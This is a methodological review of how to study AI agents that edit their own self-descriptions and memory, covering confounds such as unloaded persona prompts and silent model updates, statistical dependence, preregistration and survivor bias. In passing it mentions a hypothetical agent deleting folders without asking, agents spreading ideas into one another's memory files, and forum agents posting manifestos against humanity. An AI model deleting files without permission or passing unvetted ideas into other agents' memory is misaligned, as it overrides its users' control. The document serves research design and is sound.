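A more basic gap in the evidence is that every model read a transcript it had not produced, so the test may partly measure how readily a model copies the style of the text it reads. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much shift as sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody has yet tested how far the 23 models drift in response to their own work, which is what an agent that edits itself reads. A model's own text might change it less, because the style is already familiar, or more, because each answer reinforces the last. To find out, researchers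 would have each model do the same job and then ask it the questions.

The timing of tests can confound studies of self-editing. An agent often writes its edit at the end of a long session, and the edit takes effect at the start of the next one, when the context is nearly empty. A researcher who tests the agent just before and just after therefore changes the length of the context as well as the edited text. The effect of context could be considerable. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.17 against filler but 0.68 against an empty context, which suggests that long text of any kind has an effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the test questions at the same point in each session, after the same preceding text.

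An interruption alone can be mistaken for a successful edit. When Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences, and an example of a terse answer, Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. A similar exchange about converting units, unrelated to identity, also raised the score, from 1.54 to 2.00.

### When the self-description doesn't load

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul stopped answering as Paul. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, which sent it automatic "heartbeat" messages to make it check for things to do. After a series of these, its user greeted it on Discord, a chat service. The agent replied that it couldn't message him there and referred to Paul as somebody else.

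In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually made the agent lose its character. To test this, he replayed similar conversations, including the original word for word, with the persona prompt (the text that told the agent it was Paul) loaded on every turn. The failure never appeared in 46 trials.

The cause was in the software, which sent the persona prompt with the command that started a session but not with the commands that resumed one. The earlier conversation stayed in the context. The loss was visible in the request log, where the system prompt fell from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second.

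Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in test sessions. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. He looked for replies in which the agent treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise the chat channel, or included the stock response to a heartbeat.

| Persona prompt | Heartbeats | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded on every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 |
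| Loaded on the first turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Loaded on the first turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Loaded on the first turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| Loaded on the first turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 |

One heartbeat had as large an effect as 15. Restoring the persona prompt at the moment of the greeting prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions, which is strong evidence that the missing text was a cause. But the missing text wasn't enough on its own, because the agent didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of the 20 sessions where a conversation with a person, rich in references to Paul's character, replaced the heartbeats. That conversation differed from the heartbeats in both content and sender, so it isn't clear which difference prevented the failure.

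Some agents kept chatting normally but no longer identified as Paul. After a failure, the user's correction restored ordinary conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had received the persona prompt throughout. These counts use a coding scheme he developed after his coders disagreed about answers naming both Paul and Claude. The scheme he had fixed in advance gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the disagreement hardly affects the result. In another test, he left Paul's name out of the greeting. All ten agents seemed healthy, but they said they were Claude when he asked.

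The experiments cover only one model and one software setup, though OpenClaw users independently reported the same fault three months after the incident. OpenClaw's developers have since made reloading the default.

A fault like this can mislead a study of self-edits in two ways. It can make an edit look ineffective. For example, the agent that deleted the contracts might add its line about ambiguous requests to SOUL.md, and the software might then resume an old session without reloading the file. If the agent deletes another folder without asking, a researcher who opens the file will find the line there and may conclude that the agent ignores its own lessons. The fault can also cause an agent that has made no edit to lose its self-description. The agent may then seem to have developed a new character, though the snapshots will show no change to its files.

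Files can also be incomplete on disk. OpenClaw's release notes describe a fix for disk failures during first setup that could cut short a new instruction or identity file. Files already cut short still need repair.

Researchers can control for this by logging the exact text that the model receives on each turn and comparing it with the file. They can then put the missing text back and repeat the test, as Fraile Navarro did. A log of what the user sees isn't a substitute, because the message software in the original incident would have silently dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies and removed the stock heartbeat response, the clearest sign of the fault, from 19 others.

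### A changed product or a changed model

Software changes can alter an agent's behaviour even when both its files and the model's weights stay the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
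- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. Once such a session resumed, the software discarded the model's older reasoning on every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. It removed the line four days later.

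The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, uneven decline. To find the effect of the prompt change, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests than before, one of which showed a 3% drop. In an earlier outside audit, Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Logs on that scale can show that behaviour changed, but finding the cause required someone who could alter the software one part at a time.

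The model can change as well. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title for changes that materially affect users and that the provider doesn't disclose, including changes to weights, system prompts, and routing (the choice of which model answers a request). A name such as "deepseek-chat" is an alias, which DeepSeek has used for several versions of the model since May 2024. A dated snapshot name is meant to refer to one fixed version.

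All nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently points to, and none lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests. Setting a seed doesn't solve this, because it doesn't keep one version of a model in service.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Each check requested the probabilities that the model assigned to a single next token, and the study flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The study had no record of the true changes to compare against, so some flagged changes may be false alarms and many small changes may have gone unnoticed.

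A researcher can use the same idea on a smaller scale by sending the model a fixed set of prompts, without any of the agent's files, before and after the study. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same on two dates, using only the access an ordinary customer has. A more reliable method is to download a model with public weights, record its version, and run it on one's own machines. The no-edit copy also helps, but only if it runs at the same time as the agent, since an earlier run may have used a different version of the model.

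A provider may also update the judge model halfway through a study, which can change the scores given to the same replies. Researchers can avoid this by saving all the replies and scoring them together at the end, in random order.

Sometimes the user knowingly changes the model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent consists of its identity, memory and own code, so that it stays the same agent when somebody replaces the model or the surrounding software. This may be sensible for a personal assistant, but researchers can't assume that the same name and files mean the same model, so the log should record which model answered each request.

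### Text that came from somewhere else

The text an agent writes into its own memory may have come from another agent's message. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind Viruses* that agents can pass ideas to one another and save them in files, where the ideas survive after the software wipes the agents' contexts.

Writing such a line into a self-description is still a self-edit by the definition used so far, but the explanation for it changes. A snapshot shows when the line entered the file, but only a record of everything the agent read can show where the idea first appeared. The matching control is a copy of the agent that does the same tasks but receives no messages from other agents. If the copy writes the same line, the messages probably weren't needed. Web pages, shared documents and the user's remarks can introduce ideas in the same way, but they are much harder to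 withhold without changing the task.

Memory can also change through repeated summarising, even when nobody adds new information. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can drift from the facts as software repeatedly condenses it, using the strength of a user's preference as an example. In an invented case, "she asked for a shorter summary on Tuesday" could become "she likes short summaries" and later "she dislikes detail". Each error is small, but an agent that reads the last version will leave out things she wants. The paper proposes measuring drift as the distance between embeddings of the current memory and a trusted reference. A more direct check on behaviour is to keep the original records, have the model summarise them once, and compare a copy of the agent given that summary with a copy given the repeatedly revised one.

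### What the model does by default

Each model has habits that come from its training rather than from stored text. In the ContextEcho test, average scores after filler ranged from 0.88 for Opus 4.1 to 2.95 for GPT-4o. Two agents with identical files but running on different models could therefore describe themselves quite differently before either had done any work.

A model's constant habits can't explain why an agent's behaviour changed in a particular week, but they can explain the direction of the change. When Paul's persona prompt went missing, the agent reverted to Claude, the identity its model has from training. If an agent's self-description grows vaguer with each revision, the same habits might emerge more gradually. Habits may also shape what agents write. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the messages that spread best in their experiments kept returning to consciousness,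 persistence and resonance, largely regardless of the idea they carried. When an agent's journal turns to its own continuity, this may reflect its model's habits more than anything it learned from experience.

MicroVerse lacked a control agent with the same model and tasks but an empty self-description. Researchers can also give the original files to a different model. If that model's behaviour changes in a different direction on the same tasks, the text alone can't explain the first model's change.

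These causes can act together, as the three product changes did, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. For each cause, the table lists the trace to look for and the comparison that tests for it.

| Rival cause | Trace it leaves | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Text already in the session | Answers differ between the start and the middle of a session, though the files are the same | Ask the same questions at the same point, after real work and after filler of equal length |
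| Self-description not loaded | The file is intact, but the logged prompt is shorter or lacks a section | Restore the missing text and repeat the test |
| Changed product or setting | Agents with different files change after the same software update | Keep one software version, or reverse one change at a time |
| Changed model | Fixed prompts get different answers from some date on, even without the agent's files | Run the no-edit copy at the same time; use a dated snapshot or a downloaded model |
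| Changed judge model | Old replies receive new scores | Score all replies together at the end |
| Text from other agents | The idea appears in a message before it appears in the agent's file | Run a copy that does the same tasks without those messages |
| Repeated summarising | Notes become vaguer or stronger than the original records | Compare a copy given a single fresh summary of the records |
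| Habits from training | Agents with different or empty self-descriptions move the same way | Run an agent with no self-description, and the same files on another model |

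## How many independent observations a study has

The agent in the running example asked about 6 of 20 ambiguous requests before its edit and 13 of 20 a week later. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still turn up in about 6% of such tests. If a researcher used 200 requests each time and the counts were 60 and 130, chance variation in the agent's replies would no longer plausibly explain the difference. But the study would still contain only one agent, one edit and one week, and anything else that happened to the agent that week could affect all 200 of the later replies.

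Two observations are independent if, once you know which condition each came from, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Most formulas for error bars and significance tests assume independence. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run of a network and reports a sample size of a million. The student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Counting dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it is an easy mistake to make in studies of self-editing agents.

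### Where the dependence comes from

Sessions of one agent depend on each other because they load the same files. If an agent writes a bad rule in its second session, sessions 3 to 30 may all follow it. A researcher then sees the rule's effect 28 times, although the agent wrote it only once. Another copy started from the same snapshot might have written something else.

Copies of the same agent diverge quickly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Runs of the same agent often split within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem. This happened even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model always pick the most likely next token.

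Agents in one world depend on each other more directly. In MicroVerse, water that one character drinks is gone for the others, and a character killed in an attack can no longer revise its profile. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) studied how interaction affects eight copies of one model. Each copy received one of two private briefs about dividing a public budget. The copies then held 30 rounds of paired conversations in some runs and none in others. Before and after, each copy filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. In both budget scenarios, the answers changed by about 0.18 points more per trait when the copies had talked than when they hadn't.

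The same experiment shows how much the choice of unit matters. Zheng and colleagues also compared eight runs that had briefs and conversations with three runs that had neither. Their original analysis counted agents and gave p-values of 0.007 and 0.002 for the two scenarios. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had the same effect.) Counting runs instead gave 0.030 and 0.055, so the second result no longer passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The two analyses also used different tests, which may explain part of the difference in p-values.

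The paper's title slightly overstates what these averages show. When each copy wrote a similar amount of text alone, its answers moved about three-quarters as far as they did with conversation, and the difference could be due to chance. A copy that drifts while writing alone is still independent of the other seven. So it's unclear how strongly agents in one run come to resemble each other, but counting each run as one observation is still safer because each agent reads what the others write.

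Tasks under one seed can also be related. In a simulated world, the seed may determine events that every agent meets. When a researcher sends ten tasks to a hosted model as separate requests, a common seed probably matters much less, though the requests may still share a memory file or a time of day. In the worst case in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent with one type of memory succeeded on 45%, 90% and 75% of the same hard tasks under three seeds. The average is 70%, but a standard 95% confidence interval based on these three results runs from 13% to well over 100%. The average gap between seeds for that type of memory was smaller, at 16 points, but a researcher who had run only one of the three seeds could not have known whether the case was extreme or typical.

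### Which unit to count

The right unit depends on the claim. The table applies this to the kinds of experiment covered so far.

| Claim | Unit to count | What doesn't increase the count |
|---|---|---|
| This agent, with its present files, asks before deleting | A session started from the same snapshot | More replies within one session |
| Agents that start from these files learn to ask | An agent history, from the first snapshot onwards | More sessions of one agent |
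| A lower reflection threshold leads agents in a shared world to revise more | A world | More agents or more snapshots in one world |
| Language models tend to add constraints that protect others | A model | More runs of one model |

For the claim in the first row, 200 sessions can be 200 independent observations if the software restores the snapshot each time and stops the sessions from writing to each other's memory. The same 200 sessions count as one observation for the claim in the second row. Models can also fail to be independent, since two releases from one company may share much of their training.

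Tasks are another unit, because researchers usually want to know about more than the requests they wrote. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Uncertainty then comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from variation in the model's answers to each one, and repeating the same questions reduces only the second part.

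One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between runs. Miller's formula gives a single run of 500 tasks a standard error of about 2.1 points. Without the variation between runs, about 1.8 points remain, and repeating the same tasks would not reduce that figure. This remainder doesn't matter for a claim about these 500 tasks, but it's the larger part of the uncertainty in a claim about fixing software in general.

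Krishnamachari suggests reducing each independent run to one number, such as its average score, and doing the statistics on those numbers. He recommends at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) includes an analysis of 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical settings and different seeds. Early chance events can steer a whole community, so such a study also has to measure the spread between runs.

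### The design effect

Averaging each run is simple but can waste information, because agents in one world are usually neither identical nor independent. The design effect measures how far the data lie between these extremes:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\times \mathrm{ICC}$$

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, such as the agents in a world or the tasks under a seed. ICC stands for intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between clusters:

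$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

The numerator is the variance between clusters, and the denominator is that variance plus the variance within clusters. If worlds differ only through the luck of individual agents, the ICC is 0, D is 1, and every agent counts as a full observation. If all agents in a world behave alike but worlds differ, the ICC is 1, D equals m, and each world counts as one observation. Dividing the number of observations by D gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the usual standard error by the square root of D corrects the error bars.

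With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, 25 agents in one world count as about 7 independent observations, and 1,000 agents would count as just under 10. The effective number of independent observations in a cluster can't exceed 1/ICC, however large the cluster is.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of agents that answered the same questions up to 64 times each. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. They treat a high ICC as desirable because it means the agent answers a given question consistently, but it also means that repeated answers add little to the effective sample size. By the formula above, 64 answers to one question are equivalent to about 1.3 to 3.2 answers to different questions.

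Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling repeated trials when estimating variances, yet the formula they give for the standard error of an agent's accuracy divides by the total number of trials, as if every trial were independent. Miller warns against that calculation for repeated answers to the same question.

Miller instead recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the data rather than from an assumed ICC. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. That corresponds to a design effect of about 9, so the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, now does these calculations. But clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters, and many experiments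 on self-editing agents have only a few.

### Thirty values from three seeds

The second revert-test experiment in *Layered Mutability* has this problem. For each model and each measure of distance, Tallam calculated 30 hysteresis ratios, from ten tasks under each of three seeds. The original confidence intervals treated all 30 as independent. Tallam then widened them using an ICC of 0.17, a deliberately cautious value chosen when planning the larger study:

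$$D = 1 + (10-1)\times 0.17 = 2.53 \qquad\qquad \frac{30}{2.53}\approx 12$$

So the 30 values count as about 12 independent ones, and the intervals become about 1.6 times as wide. For GPT-4o mini and embedding distance, the interval widens from 0.72–0.85 to 0.68–0.89.

The ICCs Tallam estimated from the data were lower, at 0.015 to 0.079, which would give an effective sample of 18 to 27. But three seeds are far too few to estimate the variation between seeds, as Tallam acknowledges. The standard 95% confidence interval around the highest estimate runs from below 0 to about 0.88, so the effective sample could be anywhere between 3 and 30. The highest estimate is also suspect because it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose provider doesn't accept a seed, so "seed" was only a label on a batch of requests. Requests with the same label might resemble each other because Tallam sent them at about the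 same time, but the high estimate is more likely due to noise.

Grouping the values by seed leaves out a second source of dependence. All three seeds used the same ten tasks, and a task that produces a high ratio once will probably do so again. If the ICC among answers to one task were 0.5 (an assumed figure), grouping by task would give D = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 and an effective sample of 15. More seeds would help only a little, because with ten tasks and that ICC the effective sample cannot exceed 20.

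This does not change the pilot's verdict, which required the lower end of the interval to be above 0.30. A rough calculation puts the lower end for GPT-4o mini's embedding distance at about 0.33, even if each set of 30 values counts as only three observations.

### One world for each threshold

Dependence among agents affects the conclusion of the MicroVerse threshold study. Ng and colleagues ran one world at each reflection threshold. At the lowest threshold, 5 of 25 agents revised their profiles, compared with 1 of 25 at the highest.

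Suppose for now that the 50 agents were independent. Fisher's exact test takes it as given that six of them revised and asks how often chance would split the six at least as unevenly as five and one:

$$P(5)+P(6)=\frac{\binom{25}{5}\binom{25}{1}+\binom{25}{6}}{\binom{50}{6}}\approx 0.095$$

This probability covers only an uneven split in favour of the low threshold. An equally uneven split in favour of the high threshold is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.19. A fivefold difference in the share of agents that revised is therefore quite compatible with chance, even under the most generous assumption about independence.

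Significance is harder to reach when each world counts as one observation. An exact test on whole worlds compares the observed difference between conditions with the differences under every possible assignment of the labels "low threshold" and "high threshold". With one world in each condition, there are only two assignments, and they give differences of equal size, so the two-sided p-value is 1 whatever the agents do. With three worlds per condition, it can't be lower than 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out about one of their own comparisons. If the conditions have equal numbers of worlds, each needs at least four for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

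Taking snapshots more often doesn't add independent observations. The three worlds produced 452 scheduled records. Ng and colleagues plot the average number of boundaries over time with 95% bands, which they say describe agents within a run and don't show how much another run might differ. They also describe the 225 agent trajectories in their earlier study as repeated observations of the same 25 characters.

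The threshold almost certainly has an effect, but the study couldn't measure its size.

A researcher can work out in advance how large a study would need to be. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and 80% is the usual target. For two independent groups with true rates of 20% and 4%, a simple form of the formula that Miller gives is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.20\times0.80+0.04\times0.96\,]}{(0.20-0.04)^2}\approx 61$$

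The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. A common variant that pools the two groups when calculating the variance gives 64 agents per condition. Fisher's test is more conservative and would require about 76.

The 64 agents per condition would have to be independent, but agents in the same world are not. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.1, the design effect for a world of 25 agents is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The study then needs about 64 × 3.4 = 218 agents per condition, or nine worlds at each threshold. Nobody has measured the ICC for revisions in MicroVerse, so the next table shows how the required sample size depends on it.

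| Assumed ICC | Design effect for 25 agents | Worlds needed per threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 21 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 64 |

The rates of 20% and 4% come from six agents in total, so they're uncertain as well. If the true difference is smaller, the study needs more worlds.

Dividing a fixed number of agents into smaller worlds would give more precise estimates. Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of trials is better spread over many questions than used to repeat a few. In their example, 100 questions with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 trials each. By the same reasoning, worlds of five agents with an ICC of 0.1 would need only about 90 agents per threshold, in 18 worlds. But five characters around a water source may behave quite differently from 25, so researchers who use smaller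 worlds could end up studying something else. The advice is easier to follow for agents that work alone, and a researcher testing self-edits should usually prefer 30 agents with ten sessions each to three agents with 100 sessions each.

### When no agent changes

Small groups often produce a count of zero, which is easy to misread as evidence that something doesn't happen. In the earlier MicroVerse study, with the first seed and the lowest water cost, none of the four self-interested characters changed its moral boundaries.

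If each agent has a probability p of changing, the probability that none of four independent agents does so is (1 − p)⁴. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^4=0.05 \qquad\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

If none of four agents in one world makes a change, the true rate could still be as high as 53%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound if the agents are independent. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the four agents provide about as much information as three independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 62%.

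The rest of the study confirms that the zero meant little. With the same seed, the self-interested group gained a boundary at each of the two higher water costs. One member, Hale, made five revisions in one run but died before reflecting in six others. All four characters died in the run without changes, so some may never have had a chance to revise.

| Agents observed, none of which changed | Highest compatible rate |
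|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

The row for 20 applies to the experiments on the agent Paul, in which none of 20 sessions failed when the software loaded the persona prompt on every turn. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Finding no failures is most useful when the comparison group has many, as it did here.

### Writing the rule down first

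These calculations are valid only if the researcher chose the comparison before seeing the results. With two models, two measures of distance and a free choice of threshold, someone who looks at the data first can usually find a rule that the data satisfy. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for success before collecting the data.

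For the experiment in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam recorded a rule for success in the project's private Git repository on 16 April 2026, two days before the run. The experiment would succeed if the lower end of the confidence interval was above 0.30 on at least one measure for both models. But when the run finished on 18 April, the code applied a weaker rule, under which a single measure on a single model was enough. Tallam corrected the code 42 seconds after saving the verdict and disclosed the mismatch.

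All four combinations of model and measure passed, so both rules gave the same result. The weaker rule would have mattered if the results had been mixed. For example, if each combination had an independent 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the weaker rule would pass by luck almost 10% of the time, and the written rule about 0.2% of the time. Tallam reports that the correction changed only the lines that applied the rule, so the responses, distances and ratios stayed the same.

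It is harder to establish whether the written rule came first. The repository was private, and Tallam hadn't posted anything to a public registry or timestamp service before the run, so at first readers had only Tallam's word for the dates. Tallam later deposited the files and their history in Zenodo, a public archive. Outsiders can now read the original rule, compare it with the code and check the order in which Git recorded the changes. But Git normally takes its dates from the computer that makes each change, and a user can set them by hand, so readers can use the deposit to check whether the account is consistent but not to prove when Tallam wrote the rule. There's no sign that the dates are wrong, and someone inventing a flattering record would be unlikely to include the faulty code.

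Writing down a rule early prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient one later, but it doesn't make the rule a good test of the hypothesis, and noise alone can satisfy this one. Tallam's preference for embedding distance over edit distance came after the results, but Tallam labels it post hoc and leaves the original rule unchanged.

Unlike Nakayashiki, Zheng and colleagues did not externally register their choice of main outcome, the personality questionnaire, so a reader has to trust that they didn't choose it because it gave the clearest result.

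The registration for a study of self-edits should state the unit of analysis, the number of independent histories or worlds, and the rule for success. Otherwise a researcher can stop adding worlds when the result looks good, or switch from counting worlds to counting agents when it doesn't. Tallam's plan for the larger study fixes the seeds, tasks and ICC in advance, and includes posting a digital fingerprint of the registration to a public timestamp service before the first run. If the fingerprint matches the files Tallam later publishes, anyone can confirm that the rule existed by the timestamped date.

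## Which agents are studied and which cases are reported

Researchers choose a model and write a character for it, some agents drop out before anyone can measure them, and somebody then decides which of the others to write about. Each of these steps can bias the result. A registered rule doesn't help much if the agents in the sample are unusual, and adding more agents chosen in the same way won't remove the bias.

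### Small and inexpensive models

Experiments with many agents are expensive, which helps explain why researchers choose cheap models. A MicroVerse run of 25 agents and 300 ticks would take 7,500 turns if every agent survived, and the pilot had nine runs.

| Study | What it changed or measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues (MicroVerse) | Agents' edits to their self-descriptions | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
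| *Layered Mutability* | Behaviour after restoring a self-description | GPT-4.1 mini; then GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Altered records and lessons | Mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion parameters up; checks on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Shalev and colleagues | Rewritten system prompts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
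| Nakayashiki | One misleading lesson | 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Ding and colleagues (ContextEcho) | Long sessions already in the context | 23 models of many sizes, with Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 added later |

The two studies closest to the subject, MicroVerse and *Layered Mutability*, ran their agents entirely on small or inexpensive models. Smaller models did not consistently drift more than larger ones in ContextEcho, so its results don't support a general assumption that studies using small models exaggerate how much agents change. GPT-5 mini drifted more than GPT-5 (0.65 against 0.28 on the four-point scale), and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 drifted far more than Opus 4.1. But Mistral Large drifted more than Mistral Small (0.50 against 0.27), and Cohere's Command A drifted more than its much smaller Command R7B.

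For MicroVerse, the bias may well be upward, because Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest drift gaps. A model that readily makes personal claims after a long session might also be quick to rewrite its profile. Nobody has tested whether these two tendencies are correlated.

Results from older models do not reliably predict how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Opus 4.1 had a gap of about zero. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, larger than any in the original panel. GPT-6 had almost no gap, and Fable 5.1 fell between the two. They tested these models after completing their registered plan, so the new figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

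None of the studies in the table let Opus 5, GPT-6 or Fable 5.1 revise its own self-description over many sessions. We therefore don't know how often these models would do so, what they would write, or whether reverting the edits would restore their original behaviour. We know a little more about how models respond to lessons. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 responded as weakly to lessons as older models did. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never followed Nakayashiki's misleading lesson.

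### Characters written for a desert story

The same 25 characters appear in every MicroVerse run, and some of their backstories already include a change of heart. Thren is a former enforcer who "developed a conscience too late". Corrvan deserted a militia after watching it massacre refugees. A language model continuing such a story might easily add another change of heart, which would increase the number of revisions.

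The cast may also have affected what the agents wrote. Nyssa is a confidence trickster. Drusa's only boundary is that she won't lie about the faith itself, "only about what it costs". Hale, the water trader, "lets demand do the cruelty for him". Vows against self-deception suit characters like these. Such vows made up 24% of added boundaries, but the share could be much lower in a cast of nurses and accountants. Other characters may have reduced the number of edits. Mire's profile describes someone who "reacts to no appeal", which gives the model a reason to leave the profile unchanged.

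Researchers who study real work have to choose sessions instead of characters. The 57 sessions in ContextEcho came from 29 volunteers, disproportionately from one professional network. People who agree to publish their sessions may also have tidier or less sensitive ones than people who refuse. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on a single session that they considered representative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.63 in that session and gaps of 0.37 and 0.62 in two others. It would have looked considerably more stable if they had used the session with the 0.37 gap.

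### Agents that die before they can change

Many MicroVerse agents die before they reflect, so they never get to revise their profiles. In the pilot runs with the first seed, three of 25 agents survived at the lowest water cost and none at the two higher costs. The earliest boundary change in any group came at tick 45 at the lowest cost and at tick 11 at the higher costs. Fewer agents made changes at the higher costs, but the deaths probably make scarcity look less disruptive than it is.

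Deaths also complicate the comparison of reflection thresholds. After 40 ticks, 12 agents were alive at a threshold of 40, 17 at 80, and 10 at 150. The highest threshold had both the fewest revisions and the most deaths, so deaths may explain part of the fall from five revising agents to one, and the threshold may not have caused those deaths.

Hale shows how survival affects a single case. Its five reported revisions all came from one of nine pilot runs, and in six others it died before reflecting. Ng and colleagues don't describe the remaining two runs, so Hale made revisions in at least one run and at most three. A reader who sees only the five revisions will picture a character that often examines itself, although in most of its runs Hale died too early to do so. Ng and colleagues present the case as an example of what their software can record, which is a fair use of it.

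Mire survived four of its nine runs, or 44%. The eight characters in the two helpful groups survived about 5% of theirs, which is three or four of 72. This is weak evidence that ruthlessness keeps an agent alive, because Mire is only one character and it also started in a different place, took different actions, and had no moral boundaries. Ng and colleagues don't claim that ruthlessness helped.

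Comparing one character with a group average is also risky because one of several characters may survive often by chance. If each of the seven ruthless characters had a 20% chance of surviving any run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would survive four or more of nine runs would be about 47%. The 20% is an assumption, and Ng and colleagues had singled out Mire in advance for its lack of boundaries, not for its survival. Even so, a survival rate like Mire's would not be unusual as the highest of seven.

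Mire's survival may also have affected the results on moral change. An agent that lives longer has more time to add boundaries, so it contributes more lines to a total. If ruthless characters outlive helpful ones, they can appear to change more even when both are equally likely to revise at any given tick.

Dividing the number of revisions by the number of ticks each agent lived would help, but it wouldn't be enough if the agents that die differ from the rest. For example, agents that give their water away might be the most likely both to die and to rethink their values. A researcher could instead ask every agent to reflect at tick 10, before most deaths, or refill the water of agents that would otherwise die. A mechanical agent with perfect navigation survived all 300 ticks, so death isn't inevitable in this world.

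### Which agents become famous

Most people who have heard of agents with surprising inner lives probably learned about them from viral posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated where such posts came from on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents there claimed to be conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans, and published manifestos against humanity.

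Li used the timing of posts to estimate which agents had acted without a person's prompting. OpenClaw's heartbeat messages arrive on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, then classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

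None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, the platform's design encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. A viral post is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when nobody prompts them. These cases don't show that human-influenced posts spread more easily, because six agents picked at random from the 9,838 would include no autonomous ones about 37% of the time.

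Timing is only an indirect sign of human influence. An unprompted agent can post irregularly because its computer is unreliable, and an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may be discussing consciousness because its owner told it to in SOUL.md. Li's percentages also cover only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data, or 18%. They exclude agents that stopped after one or two posts, just as MicroVerse's revisions exclude agents that died early.

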